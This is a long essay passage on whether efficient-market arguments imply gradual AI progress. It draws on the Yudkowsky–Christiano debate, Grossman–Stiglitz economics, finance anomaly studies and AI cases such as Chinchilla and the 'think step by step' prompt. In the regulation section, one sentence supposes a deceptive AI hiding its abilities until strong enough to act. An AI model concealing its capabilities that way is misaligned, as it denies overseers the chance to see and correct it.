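Yudkowsky's most direct argument against inferring smooth progress from efficient markets also starts from sensible investors. He imagined that each animal species had an owner who copied competitors and invested where returns were predictable. The cheetahs' owner wants more speed, so he invests in muscles and tendons and envies falcons. He has no reason to copy early humans, who are slow and whose intelligence doesn't make them faster until they have enough of it to build cars. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans were not the fastest creatures on Earth as recently as a thousand years ago. A profit-seeking cheetah owner would have overlooked them for about as long as natural selection did.

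If advanced AI develops like this, some of the earlier, cheaper projects that Christiano expects to be profitable will not be. The $5 billion project six months before the $10 billion one may produce a system that can't do any paid job well. Investors who decline to fund it would not be overlooking a profit, because there is none to be made yet.

Christiano replied that the important question was when AI would start replacing the people who design robots or AI, rather than when it would become a better robot. He expected the line of research that leads to the most powerful AI to produce a mediocre version first, and he expected that version to be spectacularly valuable for speeding up research. Investors would therefore have a reason to fund this research years before the most powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky thought that by the time AI could replace human designers, the world would be about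 to end or would have ended already. They therefore disagreed about how long AI would remain useful but unimpressive at research, which is a question about the technology that can't be answered by how alert investors are.

Regulation can also weaken the incentive to invest in intermediate systems. Governments can keep useful but imperfect self-driving cars off the roads for years, and an investor who foresees this has less reason to fund them. Regulation would not delay the most dangerous systems in the same way. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky is serious when he suggests that self-driving cars may still not be on sale to ordinary people when AI ends the world. A deceptive AI could have a similar effect to regulation by hiding its abilities until it was strong enough to act, so that nobody saw the intermediate stages or made money from them.

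Yudkowsky also doubts that progress that is smooth by some measure will be smooth by the measures people care about. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though researchers can measure it only vaguely. Its rise from 5 to 15 in one year leads to a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 in a later year transforms society. Someone who found the right measure afterward could draw a perfectly regular curve through both years, but that curve would have been little help to people at the time.

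### The EfficientZero test

In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that falsified Christiano's view at the frontier of AI. EfficientZero, a program from researchers outside DeepMind, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind had put real effort into MuZero, which had used 200 million frames. If MuZero needed all those frames to play as well as EfficientZero, the improvement was as much as 2,000-fold.

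EfficientZero's gain looked smaller on inspection. Gwern estimated that the more sample-efficient version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero. Christiano roughly calculated that the field had improved fourfold one year, twofold the next and now fourfold again, which he considered fast but not a break in the trend. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary for software and did not challenge Christiano's view at all, though neither he nor Christiano regarded the fourfold estimate as settled.

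Beth Barnes, who took part in the discussion, had wondered why DeepMind had not already tried one of EfficientZero's main techniques, which seemed obvious to her and which people had been discussing since around 2018. A friend at DeepMind told her that the company had tried it, before it was concerned with learning from little data, and that it had not helped. DeepMind then seems to have ignored the idea for a while, but it published similar results soon after the exchange. Defenders of efficiency can fairly say that the leading laboratory had already tested the idea. But DeepMind apparently did not return to it as soon as its goals changed, so for some time the technique may have been a modest overlooked gain.

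Yudkowsky conceded the point to Christiano and admitted that he had rushed to share exciting news. But he said a single case could not settle much, because even a world with large, sudden jumps would look uneventful nearly all the time. Christiano would be slightly more right there in most weeks, but once every year or two an event would favor Yudkowsky by more than enough to make up for it. Christiano agreed that this was only one case among many. He still wanted credit every time something turned out to be boring, and he had offered to bet on translation, computer vision, robotics or anything else Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky found it hard to name a suitable event because he thought most of the future was not very predictable.

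## The middle view: gains remain up to the cost of finding them

During the 2021 debate, Christiano said he would be surprised if research that cost $X produced something worth far more than $X. People who take a middle view of the analogy generalize this comparison. They think competition removes the gains that are cheap to find and leaves those that would cost about as much to find as they are worth. They can agree with Christiano that cheaply found gains are rare and with Yudkowsky that large gains may remain.

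The rule comes from a paradox in finance. Suppose share prices already reflected everything anyone could learn about companies. Nobody would then pay for research, because a trader could learn as much from the price as from months of reading accounts. But if nobody did research, prices would no longer contain that information, and the first trader to do some would have an advantage. A market where information costs money therefore can't settle at perfect efficiency. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz showed that it could settle instead at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

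### Traders who pay to know and traders who watch the price

The model has a safe asset and a risky one. To keep the formulas short, suppose that the safe asset pays no interest. The risky asset pays

u = θ + ε.

Anyone can pay a cost c to learn θ in advance, but nobody can learn ε in advance. For a share in an umbrella company, θ might be the state of its order book, which a diligent analyst could find out, and ε might be next year's rainfall. The two parts are independent and normally distributed.

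All traders start out alike. They dislike risk to the same degree, which the model measures with a number a, and each of them decides whether to pay c. An informed trader, who knows θ and sees the price P, buys

(θ − P) / (aσ²)

units, where σ² is the variance of ε. The trader buys more when the expected profit on each unit is larger, and less when the remaining risk or the dislike of risk is greater. Uninformed traders follow the same rule but have to estimate θ from the price, so they face more risk. They can make this estimate because they have watched the market long enough to know how prices and payoffs usually go together.

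If the price depended only on θ, uninformed traders could infer θ exactly from the price, and nobody would need to pay to learn it. Grossman and Stiglitz avoid this by letting the supply of the asset vary randomly in a way that uninformed traders can't see. A high price may then mean that informed traders have good news, or only that few units are for sale. Later economists often attribute the random supply to noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's worth, such as needing cash.

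Let λ be the fraction of traders who are informed, x the supply and x̄ its average. What an uninformed trader can work out from the price is

w = θ − (aσ²/λ)(x − x̄),

which is θ plus some noise. The noise term shrinks as λ grows, because the orders of informed traders then have more influence on the price. Every trader who pays for information therefore makes the price a better guide for those who haven't paid, and so reduces the advantage of being informed. Traders keep switching between the groups until both do equally well, after allowing for the cost c.

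### How much of the information reaches the price

In the model, ρ², the squared correlation between the price and θ, measures how informative the price is. It is 0 if the price carries no information about θ and 1 if the price reveals θ completely. The result also depends on n, the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. When n = 1, half of the uncertainty about the asset can be learned.

An informed trader still faces the variance of ε. An uninformed trader faces that and whatever part of θ the price fails to reveal, which makes the total risk

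1 + n(1 − ρ²)

times as large. In this model, information is worth exactly its cost when that ratio equals e^(2ac). Setting the two equal gives

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n.

The product ac is easier to interpret with money attached. Gârleanu and Pedersen (2016), in *Efficiently Inefficient Markets for Assets and Asset Management*, extend the model to professional fund managers and use a = 0.00003 for a typical investor with $100,000. With that value and n = 1, the formula gives these results:

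| ac | Cost of information to the investor | Informativeness of the price (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about $330 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | about $1,700 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | about $3,300 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | about $6,700 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | $10,000 | 0.18 |

When information costs $1,700, the price reflects 89% of what traders could learn, and the hidden 11% is just enough to repay those who look for it. Quadrupling the cost more than quadruples the hidden part, to 49%. Above about $11,600, nobody buys the information, and the price contains no information about θ. If information is cheap enough, everybody buys it. The formula applies only between these extremes, when some traders buy information and others don't.

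The price is more informative when information is cheaper or better (a higher n). It is also more informative when traders are less averse to risk, because informed traders then place larger orders.

### More noise, more informed traders

The formula does not include the amount of noise, which is odd, since random supply is the only thing that hides θ from uninformed traders. Suppose the standard deviation of supply doubles. At first the price is a worse guide to θ, but this makes private information more valuable, so more traders pay for it and their orders pull the price back towards θ. In the model these effects cancel exactly, so if 20% of traders were informed before, 40% are informed afterwards and ρ² is unchanged.

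If noise falls to a tenth of its original level, the informed fraction falls from 20% to 2%, again with no change in ρ². Very few people then do research, but there is so little noise that their orders are easy to detect. If noise disappears completely and information is cheap enough for a lone buyer to want it, there is no equilibrium, which establishes the paradox as a theorem. If even a few traders were informed, the price would reveal θ to everyone, and each informed trader would do better to stop paying. If none were informed, the price would reveal nothing, and someone would gain by buying the information.

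Trade dwindles before the market reaches that point. When nearly everybody has the same beliefs, traders have little reason to deal, and a market that costs money to run may close. Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they were trying to "redefine the Efficient Markets notion, not destroy it." They could prove their conclusions only for this example, which assumes a particular attitude to risk and normal distributions. The exact cancellation of noise is therefore a weak basis for claims about any real market, let alone about AI research, but the basic logic of the paradox doesn't depend on it.

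### Efficiently inefficient markets

The economist and fund manager Lasse Heje Pedersen calls markets "efficiently inefficient" in his 2015 book of that title. He argues that they are inefficient enough for money managers to recover their costs, but efficient enough that the profits left after costs do not attract more managers.

Gârleanu and Pedersen estimate the size of the inefficiency from the fees that investors are willing to pay. If managers charge 1% a year and investors have an ordinary dislike of risk, a trader with the managers' information faces about 94% as much uncertainty (measured as a standard deviation) as one who sees only the price. If uninformed investing earns an excess return of 0.4 per unit of risk, informed investing then has to earn about 0.53. They consider a difference of this size hard to detect in real data, so a market can support a profession of researchers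 and still appear efficient in statistical tests.

Each trader in the original model pays the cost c alone, but in their model a fund manager can pay it once and invest for thousands of clients. As it becomes easier for clients to find good managers, more money goes to fewer managers, and prices approach full efficiency even if the information remains very expensive. Efficiency therefore depends on the cost of information relative to the amount of money that shares it.

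Large investors have an advantage for the same reason. At the level of inefficiency in this example, an investor should look for an informed manager only if finding and checking one costs at most 1% of the amount invested. Someone with $100,000 can justify spending $1,000 on the search, while a pension fund with $1 billion can justify spending $10 million and send people around the world to interview managers.

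### Costly experiments and large gaps

On the middle view, if search is expensive, an AIDS vaccine can remain undiscovered until a firm expects it to earn back the cost of the research. This avoids the absurd conclusion in Farmer and Lo's example that nobody could ever develop one. Farmer and Lo suggest widening the definition of an efficient market so that people with a competitive advantage can make consistent profits. An investment manager's profits in an efficient market may then be a fair reward for unusual skill or effort.

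A simple calculation gives the size of the gains that should remain in AI. Suppose that testing a new training method costs K and succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, it creates a total value V, of which the developer who ran the test keeps a share s. The test is worth running if psV is greater than K. Competing developers will therefore leave alone any gain worth less than

V = K/(ps).

A developer can try some methods on a small model but can see the value of others only in a full-scale training run.

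| | Small test is enough | Full-scale test needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test (K) | $1 million | $100 million |
| Chance of success (p) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Share of the value kept (s) | one half | one half |
| Largest gain that competitors leave alone | $40 million | $4 billion |

Suppose that either method would save the industry $500 million if it worked, and that a developer who tests it would gain $12.5 million on average. If a small test is enough, somebody should already have run it. But if the method needs a full-scale test that costs more than the expected gain, sensible developers will decline, and a very large improvement may go untried even though everybody in the field has thought of it.

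Under the middle view, an untried method is not an overlooked gain if the expected reward from testing it is less than the cost of the test. The view therefore allows very large gains before search costs are subtracted, but almost none afterward. It is easy to misuse because anyone confronted with a large missed improvement can say that it must have been expensive to find, just as a defender of market efficiency can always adjust the normal return. To test that claim, someone has to estimate the cost of the test, K, and the method's chance of working, p, without looking at whether it eventually worked.

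Which part of the search takes the most effort also matters. A commenter under *ML is an inefficient market*, who admitted to limited experience in machine learning, found that other people had already tried or published most of the commenter's ideas. In this account, several experienced researchers often had the same idea, and the one who succeeded had overcome an obstacle that stopped the others. If this is typical, most of the effort goes into making an idea work, and the number of people who have thought of it is weak evidence about whether the gain is still available. But this is one person's impression, which the commenter limited to problems that researchers find interesting and reasonably tractable.

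As in fund management, scale affects who can pay to search for gains. A failed $100 million experiment might ruin a small company but barely matter to a large one, which can also use a successful method in more products. The largest developers therefore determine how large a gain can remain unfound at a given search cost. Their size should make the remaining gains smaller, but it also weakens the argument that competition will eliminate them, because perhaps only a handful of companies can afford the most expensive tests.

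Cheaper experiments should shrink the gaps, just as cheaper information makes prices more informative in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. But Simonian's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* argues that in financial markets where large language models do much of the analysis, cheaper information processing increases inefficiency, because data mining produces more false positives. Grossman and Stiglitz exclude this problem by assuming that anyone who pays c learns the true value of θ. A developer who runs a cheap experiment may draw a false conclusion from it, and a thousand such experiments will produce many lucky results that fail at full scale.

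### What the searchers have to know beforehand

A trader in the model knows what information costs and how useful it will be before buying it. Uninformed traders know how to interpret the price because they have seen the market operate many times. Research is less repetitive. A truly new training method has no long record of attempts, so p in the calculation above can only be a subjective estimate.

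If a method has a 1 in 10 chance of success but researchers think the chance is 1 in 1,000, they will leave alone gains a hundred times larger than they would if they knew the true odds. This can happen even if they pursue every profit they can see, because the search-cost bound applies only to gains that researchers would expect to find, not to those they have wrongly dismissed. The middle view therefore allows for Yudkowsky's strange insight, which nobody values properly before its discovery. To rule it out, Christiano would also have to claim that researchers' opinions about neglected methods are roughly right.

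Equilibrium also takes time. Farmer and Lo describe computer simulations of markets in which trading strategies gain or lose capital according to their success. Patterns in prices tend to disappear as profitable strategies evolve to exploit them, but only over a long period, during which traders can make a lot of money and new patterns can appear. If research behaves similarly, a field might move towards the search-cost bound for years and still have gains well above it, especially if new discoveries keep creating opportunities faster than people can use them.

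### Who pays the searchers

The analogy is also weak because the rewards come from different sources. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, informed traders tend to buy when the asset is too cheap and sell when it is too expensive, so the people on the other side of those trades, most obviously noise traders, lose money. A developer who finds a better training method is paid by users who want the product, and can profit without those users making a mistake.

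Even in finance, trading can create value as well as transfer it. In *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, Pedersen disputes the familiar claim that active and passive investors must earn the same on average before costs. Passive investors have to trade too, because companies issue and repurchase shares and the shares in an index change. Active managers as a group can therefore earn their fees, and their work helps direct capital to where it is useful. Still, an individual trader usually profits because someone else accepted a bad price.

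*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, foreknowledge and discovery. Foreknowledge is early news of something everybody will eventually find out, such as next year's weather. Discovery is knowledge that would stay hidden unless somebody looked for it, such as whether an alloy with a very high melting point can be made.

His example of foreknowledge is an economy with one good, corn. Each person has claims to 200 units next year if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of corn today if it pays out after a good harvest, and 0.5 if it pays out after a bad one. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell the 80 bad-harvest claims for 40 units and use them to buy 133 more good-harvest claims. That person ends up with 333 units, and the buyers of the bad-harvest claims get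 nothing in return. If everybody had learned the news at once, prices would have changed and each person would still have had 200 units, so the information is worthless to the group even though it is very valuable to one person who learns it alone.

Early news is useful to people as a group if they can act on it by planting something different. Hirshleifer shows that the private reward can still be out of proportion to this benefit, so traders may spend too much on getting news early. A discovery such as a new alloy or a cheaper way to train an AI system can make everybody better off, but the discoverer may receive very little of the benefit. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, in 1794. Cotton production grew enormously, but Whitney and his associates spent years and a great deal of money trying, mostly without success, to stop people from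 copying the machine.

In the calculation above, s is very low for an inventor in Whitney's position. If s falls from one half to one hundredth, the largest gain that competitors leave alone becomes fifty times bigger, rising from $40 million to $2 billion for the small $1 million test. Even if everybody knows the odds and acts rationally, a large improvement that costs little to test can go untried because the developer who paid for the test would keep so little of the improvement's value. Unlike the gain behind an expensive experiment, this gain is overlooked in the full sense, since it is worth far more than it would cost to find.

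Hirshleifer noticed that Whitney could also have profited by speculating on cotton prices or buying land suitable for growing cotton, since he was the first to know that it would become much easier to process. An AI developer with a method that sharply reduced the need for chips could, in principle, bet on the shares of companies that the method would affect. But the inventor's wealth limits such bets, and unrelated events may move the price the other way. The profits from speculation may be far too small to pay for the research, or more than enough.

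Stiglitz made a related point about hiring in his 2001 Nobel lecture. An employer who discovers that a worker is better than other employers realize has found a bargain. But if the others learn this, they will bid up the worker's wage, and the first employer will lose the return on the search. Stiglitz concluded that firms will invest in screening workers only if competition between the screeners is imperfect. An economy must therefore have some imperfect information or some imperfect competition, and in practice it has both.

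Because of the same trade-off, more competition among AI developers may not reduce missed gains. More developers would mean more people searching, which should leave fewer gains behind. But there would also be more imitators, who reduce the share of a gain that its finder can keep, so a gain must be worth more before anyone will look for it. A crowded field with rapid copying could therefore leave larger gains untouched than a field with two or three companies that keep their methods secret.

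## How large the overlooked gains are, in finance and in AI research

Financial economists have measured the gains that competitors overlook much more carefully than anyone in AI has. They have published hundreds of anomalies, each apparently a profit that traders had missed, and other economists have tested whether the profits were real and whether they lasted.

### Momentum

One of the best-known anomalies is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for some months. Jegadeesh and Titman tested it on American shares from 1965 to 1989 in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (1993). At the start of each month they ranked the shares by their return over the previous six months and divided the list into tenths. A hypothetical trader bought the top tenth (the winners) and sold short the bottom tenth (the losers), which meant borrowing those shares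 and selling them. The trader held each position for six months, and so revised about a sixth of the portfolio each month.

The winners gained 1.74% a month on average and the losers 0.79%. The short sales paid for the purchases, so the strategy earned the difference, about 0.95% a month for each dollar invested in winners. A higher beta can't explain this, because the losers had a slightly higher beta than the winners. The trader had to replace about 85% of the portfolio every six months, but after allowing 0.5% for the cost of each trade and adjusting for market risk, Jegadeesh and Titman still found a return of 9.29% a year. The strategy lost about 7% in the average January and made a profit in only two months out of three.

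Momentum trading uses only past prices, so its profits contradict even the weak form of market efficiency. The strategy was also no secret. Jegadeesh and Titman recount that an economist named Levy claimed in 1967 to have made abnormal returns with a similar rule. Jensen and Bennington replied in 1970 that he had examined 68 rules before choosing that one. They tested it mainly on other years and found that it did no better than holding shares. Academics later turned to the opposite strategy of buying past losers. Meanwhile, most of the mutual funds in one set of studies tended to buy shares that had risen over the previous quarter.

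Jegadeesh and Titman tried 32 versions of their strategy, which invites the objection Jensen and Bennington had made to Levy, that if you test enough strategies, some will appear to work by luck. But all 32 made money, and 31 of the results were statistically significant. Even after allowing for 32 attempts, the strongest result had less than a 0.06% chance of arising by luck. If Jegadeesh and Titman were right, economists had dismissed a real profit on reasonable grounds for more than twenty years.

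### What happens after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 patterns from 80 published studies, which can show what is typical in a way that one anomaly can't. For each pattern, they calculated what a trader would have earned by buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. They compared these returns during the years covered by the original study, between the end of its data and its publication, and after publication.

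| Period | Average return a month, before costs |
|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| After the study's data end, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

When McLean and Pontiff compared each pattern with its own earlier record, returns were 26% lower after the data ended and 58% lower after publication. (The simple averages in the table give slightly different falls because they don't make this comparison.)

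The 26% fall is mostly due to luck and selective reporting. A researcher who searches enough data will find patterns that arose by chance, and these should stop working after the period studied, whether or not anyone publishes them. Some traders may also have read drafts and started trading early, which would have reduced returns too, so luck and selective reporting can explain at most 26%. At least 32 percentage points of the 58% fall should therefore be due to traders who learned of the pattern from its publication.

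Several other findings support this interpretation. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares concerned, and traders sold short more of the shares that the pattern predicted would do badly. Returns fell most for the patterns that had looked most profitable, and stayed higher for patterns concentrated in shares that are risky or expensive to trade. Returns in the first two years after publication were about the same as just before it, then fell further in the third and fourth years. If the returns had simply been a reward for risk, publication should not have made much difference, because it would have given investors no reason to trade differently.

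On average, the original studies covered 27 years, and the typical pattern earned about 7% a year over that period. After a journal published the pattern, traders took several years to reduce the profit, which is slow for a market where people can buy and sell in seconds. But these returns don't include trading costs, and many of the patterns may never have been real.

### The dispute over replication

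Hou, Xue and Zhang (*Replicating Anomalies*, 2020) tested 452 anomalies with one set of procedures and found that 65% failed the usual test of statistical significance. With a stricter test that allowed for the number of patterns examined, 82% failed. They concluded that markets are more efficient than economists had recognized.

Much of the explanation is how studies treat tiny companies. Hou, Xue and Zhang note in an earlier version of *Replicating Anomalies* (2017) that the smallest companies make up about 60% of the stocks on American exchanges but only 3% of their total value. Many studies give each stock equal weight, so their results depend mainly on companies whose shares a large investor could hardly trade. Hou and colleagues weighted stocks by the value of the company. Momentum survived, but with a smaller profit than Jegadeesh and Titman had reported. Replications failed just as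 often when they used only the years that the original studies had covered, so traders who learned from publication can't have caused most of the failures.

They also calculate how selective reporting could fill a literature with false discoveries. Suppose researchers test 300 patterns, of which 100 are real. If the test detects 40% of the real patterns and wrongly accepts 5% of the 200 false ones, it yields 40 true discoveries and 10 false ones, so 80% of the reported discoveries are true. If researchers then adjust their methods until a quarter of the patterns that failed the test appear to pass, they add 15 real patterns and about 48 false ones, and the share of true discoveries falls to 49%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows that a modest amount of adjustment can greatly increase the share of false discoveries.

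In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They start from Hou and colleagues' result, in which 35% of patterns passed, and change the method one step at a time.

| Step | Share of patterns that pass |
|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues' result | 35% |
| Use a longer sample, more patterns and different portfolio rules | 55.6% |
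| Drop patterns that the original studies had not found significant | 61.3% |
| Subtract the return due to market risk | 82.4% |
| Apply a standard correction for testing many patterns | 75.6% |
| Use a Bayesian correction instead | 82.4% |

The Bayesian correction starts from the assumption that each pattern earns nothing, which pulls every estimate towards zero. But it also counts similar patterns as evidence for one another, so if several ways of identifying cheap shares all predict returns, each is more believable. In Jensen and colleagues' data these two effects cancel out. The result also holds in a sample from 93 countries, and the figure falls only to about 80% when they allow for journals' preference for strong results.

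Most of the gap between 35% and 82.4% arises before the Bayesian method is applied. About 21 points come from the sample and the portfolio rules, and another 21 from adjusting for market risk. This adjustment raises the joint-hypothesis problem again, because the number of anomalies depends on the model of normal returns. It seems reasonable for judging whether traders missed an excess return, while the portfolio rules are more a matter of judgment. Two of the three economists also work for AQR, an asset manager that may use similar strategies, so they have an interest in the answer, though that does not make them wrong.

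Jensen and colleagues also doubt that a fall in returns shows that a pattern was false. Anyone who starts out sceptical should expect future returns to be lower than the reported ones, even if the pattern is real. In their data the fall is somewhat larger than a sceptic should expect, so arbitrage or data mining may explain the rest. They also cite Jacobs and Müller's study of stock markets around the world, in which returns fell reliably after publication only in the United States. This counts against the idea that traders read about a pattern in a journal and trade the profit away, unless they do so mainly in the market where trading is cheapest.

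### What is left after costs

A statistically sound pattern can still be worthless to a trader. Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimate that the average anomaly's expected return since 2005 is about 0.04% a month, or half a percent a year, after publication and ordinary trading costs. They leave out the cost of borrowing shares to sell short, which they put at roughly 0.1–0.2% a month, and the tendency of large orders to move the price. Either could wipe out the remaining return. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) reports that the 0.04% assumes careful trading to keep costs down, and that the average is about –0.01% if the trader follows the original instructions. Combining many anomalies doesn't help much. Combinations that earned 2.5–3.8% a month before costs up to 2005 earned between nothing and 0.2% a month after costs in later years.

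*Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs* (Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet, 2025) finds that 162 anomalies returned an average of 0.14% a month before the fees for borrowing shares and –0.01% after them. The profit came from the shares that traders sold short, and it was concentrated in those that were expensive to borrow. Without the 12% of cases that had high fees, the anomalies made no profit even before fees.

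This is close to what the middle view predicts, since closing the remaining gap costs about as much as it pays. But the result concerns standard strategies, and a better trader might do better. Malamud, Jensen and colleagues (2026) find in *Machine learning and the implementable efficient frontier* that many machine-learning strategies have poor returns after costs because they chase short-lived patterns in small companies. Strategies that account for trading costs from the start do better. This also fits the middle view if few people can build such strategies, since part of the profit then pays for their skill.

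Momentum in 1965–1989 is harder to explain in this way. Jegadeesh and Titman subtracted estimated trading costs more than twice as high as one study had found for large investors, and a profit of 9% a year remained. They did not subtract borrowing fees, but by their main measure the excess return came from the winners, which a trader could have bought without borrowing shares. Computers and data were much more expensive then, but they seem unlikely to have used up a profit of this size for a large fund. The profit left after costs therefore seems to have been large in earlier decades and very small since about 2005.

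### The data that large models were missing

AI research has no equivalent of finance's list of 97 gains with returns before and after publication. But individual gains can be compared with the cost of finding them, and one of the best-documented cases comes from the training of large language models.

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use it to train a larger model or to train a smaller one on more text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so doubling a model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on.

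In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers with ten times as much computing power make their models about 5.5 times larger but increase the training text only 1.8 times. Over the next two years, developers built much larger models but barely increased the text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on 300 billion tokens.

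In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported that this division was wrong, and that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, both should grow a little more than threefold. To test this rule, they trained Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%, and needed much less computing power to run because it was smaller.

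Hoffmann's team fitted a formula to their results to predict a model's errors from its parameters and tokens. By that formula, a model with the right balance of the two could have matched Gopher with about a quarter of the computing power. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization, later found a mistake in the fit, and their corrected formula gives about half. Anyone who trained a large model by the 2020 advice therefore used roughly two to four times as much computing power as necessary.

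Finding this out took more than 400 training runs, on models from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. Most used far less computing power than training Chinchilla did. In one of the three sets of experiments, each run used between 0.001% and 0.5% as much. If the average run used 0.1%, 400 runs would have used 40% as much computing power as training Chinchilla once.

A developer who knew that the advice was wrong would have recovered this cost on the next large model, but nobody knew before the experiments. A developer who saw a one-in-five chance of finding a better rule would have needed plans to train about three or four more models on Gopher's scale to justify the search, and few developers in 2020 had such plans. As budgets rose, the same percentage saving was worth more money, and eventually the search was worth its cost, much as an invention in Barzel's model becomes worth launching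 once its benefits have grown enough. The case fits the search-cost bound fairly well, at least for a single company.

It fits less well for the industry as a whole, because several companies trained large models by the old advice and any of them could have used the answer. The search may also have cost more than necessary. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result using only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and traced it to technical choices such as leaving some of the computing out of the calculation and tuning small models badly. A sceptic could probably have cast doubt on the advice for much less than the price of 400 runs, although a mistake is easier to find once somebody has shown that it exists.

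Developers no longer follow the 2022 rule closely either. It minimizes the cost of training, but a company whose model has millions of users also has to pay to run it, and smaller models are cheaper to run. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. This is mostly a change in what developers want to minimize, so it isn't fair to count it as a second mistake of the same kind.

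### One added sentence

Two months after the Chinchilla result, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google reported a gain that required no training. A version of GPT-3 got 17.7% of a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems right when they asked for the answer directly. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" made the model write out its reasoning first and raised its score to 78.7%. On a harder set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

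They tried 16 sentences. Several others that encouraged reasoning also scored above 70%, while irrelevant ones, such as a remark about a good restaurant nearby, did not help. The exact wording therefore mattered less than getting the model to work through the problem.

The easier set contained 600 problems. At the price OpenAI then charged, about six cents per thousand tokens, testing one sentence on all of them would have cost about $20. Trying a thousand sentences to find a good one would have cost about $20,000, plus the time to write them. More than quadrupling a leading model's score on arithmetic problems was very likely worth at least that much to its developer. "Think step by step" is also ordinary advice that a teacher might give a child, so a person could have thought of it without a computer search.

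In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a similar sentence, about splitting a problem into steps, but did not measure its effect. When Kojima's team tested that sentence, it scored 72.2%. For about fifteen months, anyone who read Reynolds and McDonell's paper could have run the $20 experiment. On the middle view, a large gain is least likely to be overlooked when the idea is public and the test is cheap, as they were here.

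A defender of the middle view can fairly reply that researchers found the gain soon after it became large. The added sentence helped smaller models much less, and the version of GPT-3 that gave these scores had been available for only a few months. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google had already shown in January 2022 that large models reason better when the prompt includes worked examples. With eight such examples, Kojima's team got 93% on the easier problems, so the added sentence was a simpler way to get part of a gain that others had just found.

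But the replies mostly give reasons to think the delay was shorter, and few to think the cost was higher. The best remaining explanation is probably that nobody could own the sentence. As with Whitney's cotton gin, others could copy it immediately, so its finder could keep very little of its value. That explains why no company set up a department to look for such sentences. It explains less well why OpenAI missed it, since OpenAI sold access to the model and would have benefited from selling a better one. Nor does it explain why academics, who are rewarded for publishing results that everyone can use, took so long to do a cheap experiment. They may not have expected it to work. The case is hard to reconcile with the search-cost bound unless the bound allows for researchers who badly misjudge what is worth trying.

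Turning the trick into a reliable product was expensive. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to reason at length before answering. OpenAI now tells users that they don't need to ask its reasoning models to think step by step, because the models already do so. A full account of the gain would have to include what developers spent to improve the ability that the one-sentence prompt had revealed.

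### The gains that nobody has found

Both AI cases are known only because someone eventually found the gain. If another simple sentence would improve today's models just as much but nobody has tried it, it can't appear in a list of known cases. Such a list therefore gives only a lower limit on the gains that competitors overlooked, and the true total may be much larger. The list is especially unreliable if a few large advances account for most algorithmic progress, because missing one would leave out much of the total.

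The delay before each discovery gives a rough idea of how many gains remain undiscovered. Suppose researchers find six large gains a year, each of which had been available for two years. If the field is in a steady state, about twelve such gains are available but undiscovered at any moment, six for each year of delay. These figures are only an illustration, and the method works only for gains that somebody eventually finds. A gain that stays hidden for fifty years doesn't affect the average delay until it is found.

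Famous cases can also mislead in the other direction, because the failures are missing from the record. The effort that went into Kojima's experiment does not include the effort other people put into clever prompts that they tried and never wrote about. Hou and colleagues make the same complaint about finance, where researchers have tested many patterns, found nothing and left the results unreported.

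In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tried to correct for this in one area. They took many published improvements to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and tested them all under the same conditions. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. The result resembles Hou and colleagues' finding about anomalies, and it means that finding a real improvement probably takes more attempts. The bound still fails for the added sentence, because even a thousand failed attempts would have taken little effort.

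McLean and Pontiff could measure the typical pattern because they followed a list of published claims, including 12 that showed weak returns even in the original years when recalculated. To do a similar study of AI, researchers would have to list untested ideas, record the cost of testing each one and its estimated chance of success, and then pay to test them all. The study would still miss ideas that nobody had thought of, but it could show how often researchers leave a cheap and valuable test undone.

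## Why correct traders and correct researchers may be unable to act

A gain can also stay unclaimed because someone who correctly judges its value lacks the means to take it. Financial economists call the obstacles to trading on a correct opinion the limits of arbitrage. These limits matter for the search-cost bound because they can leave gains unclaimed that are worth far more than the cost of finding them.

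### Trading with other people's money

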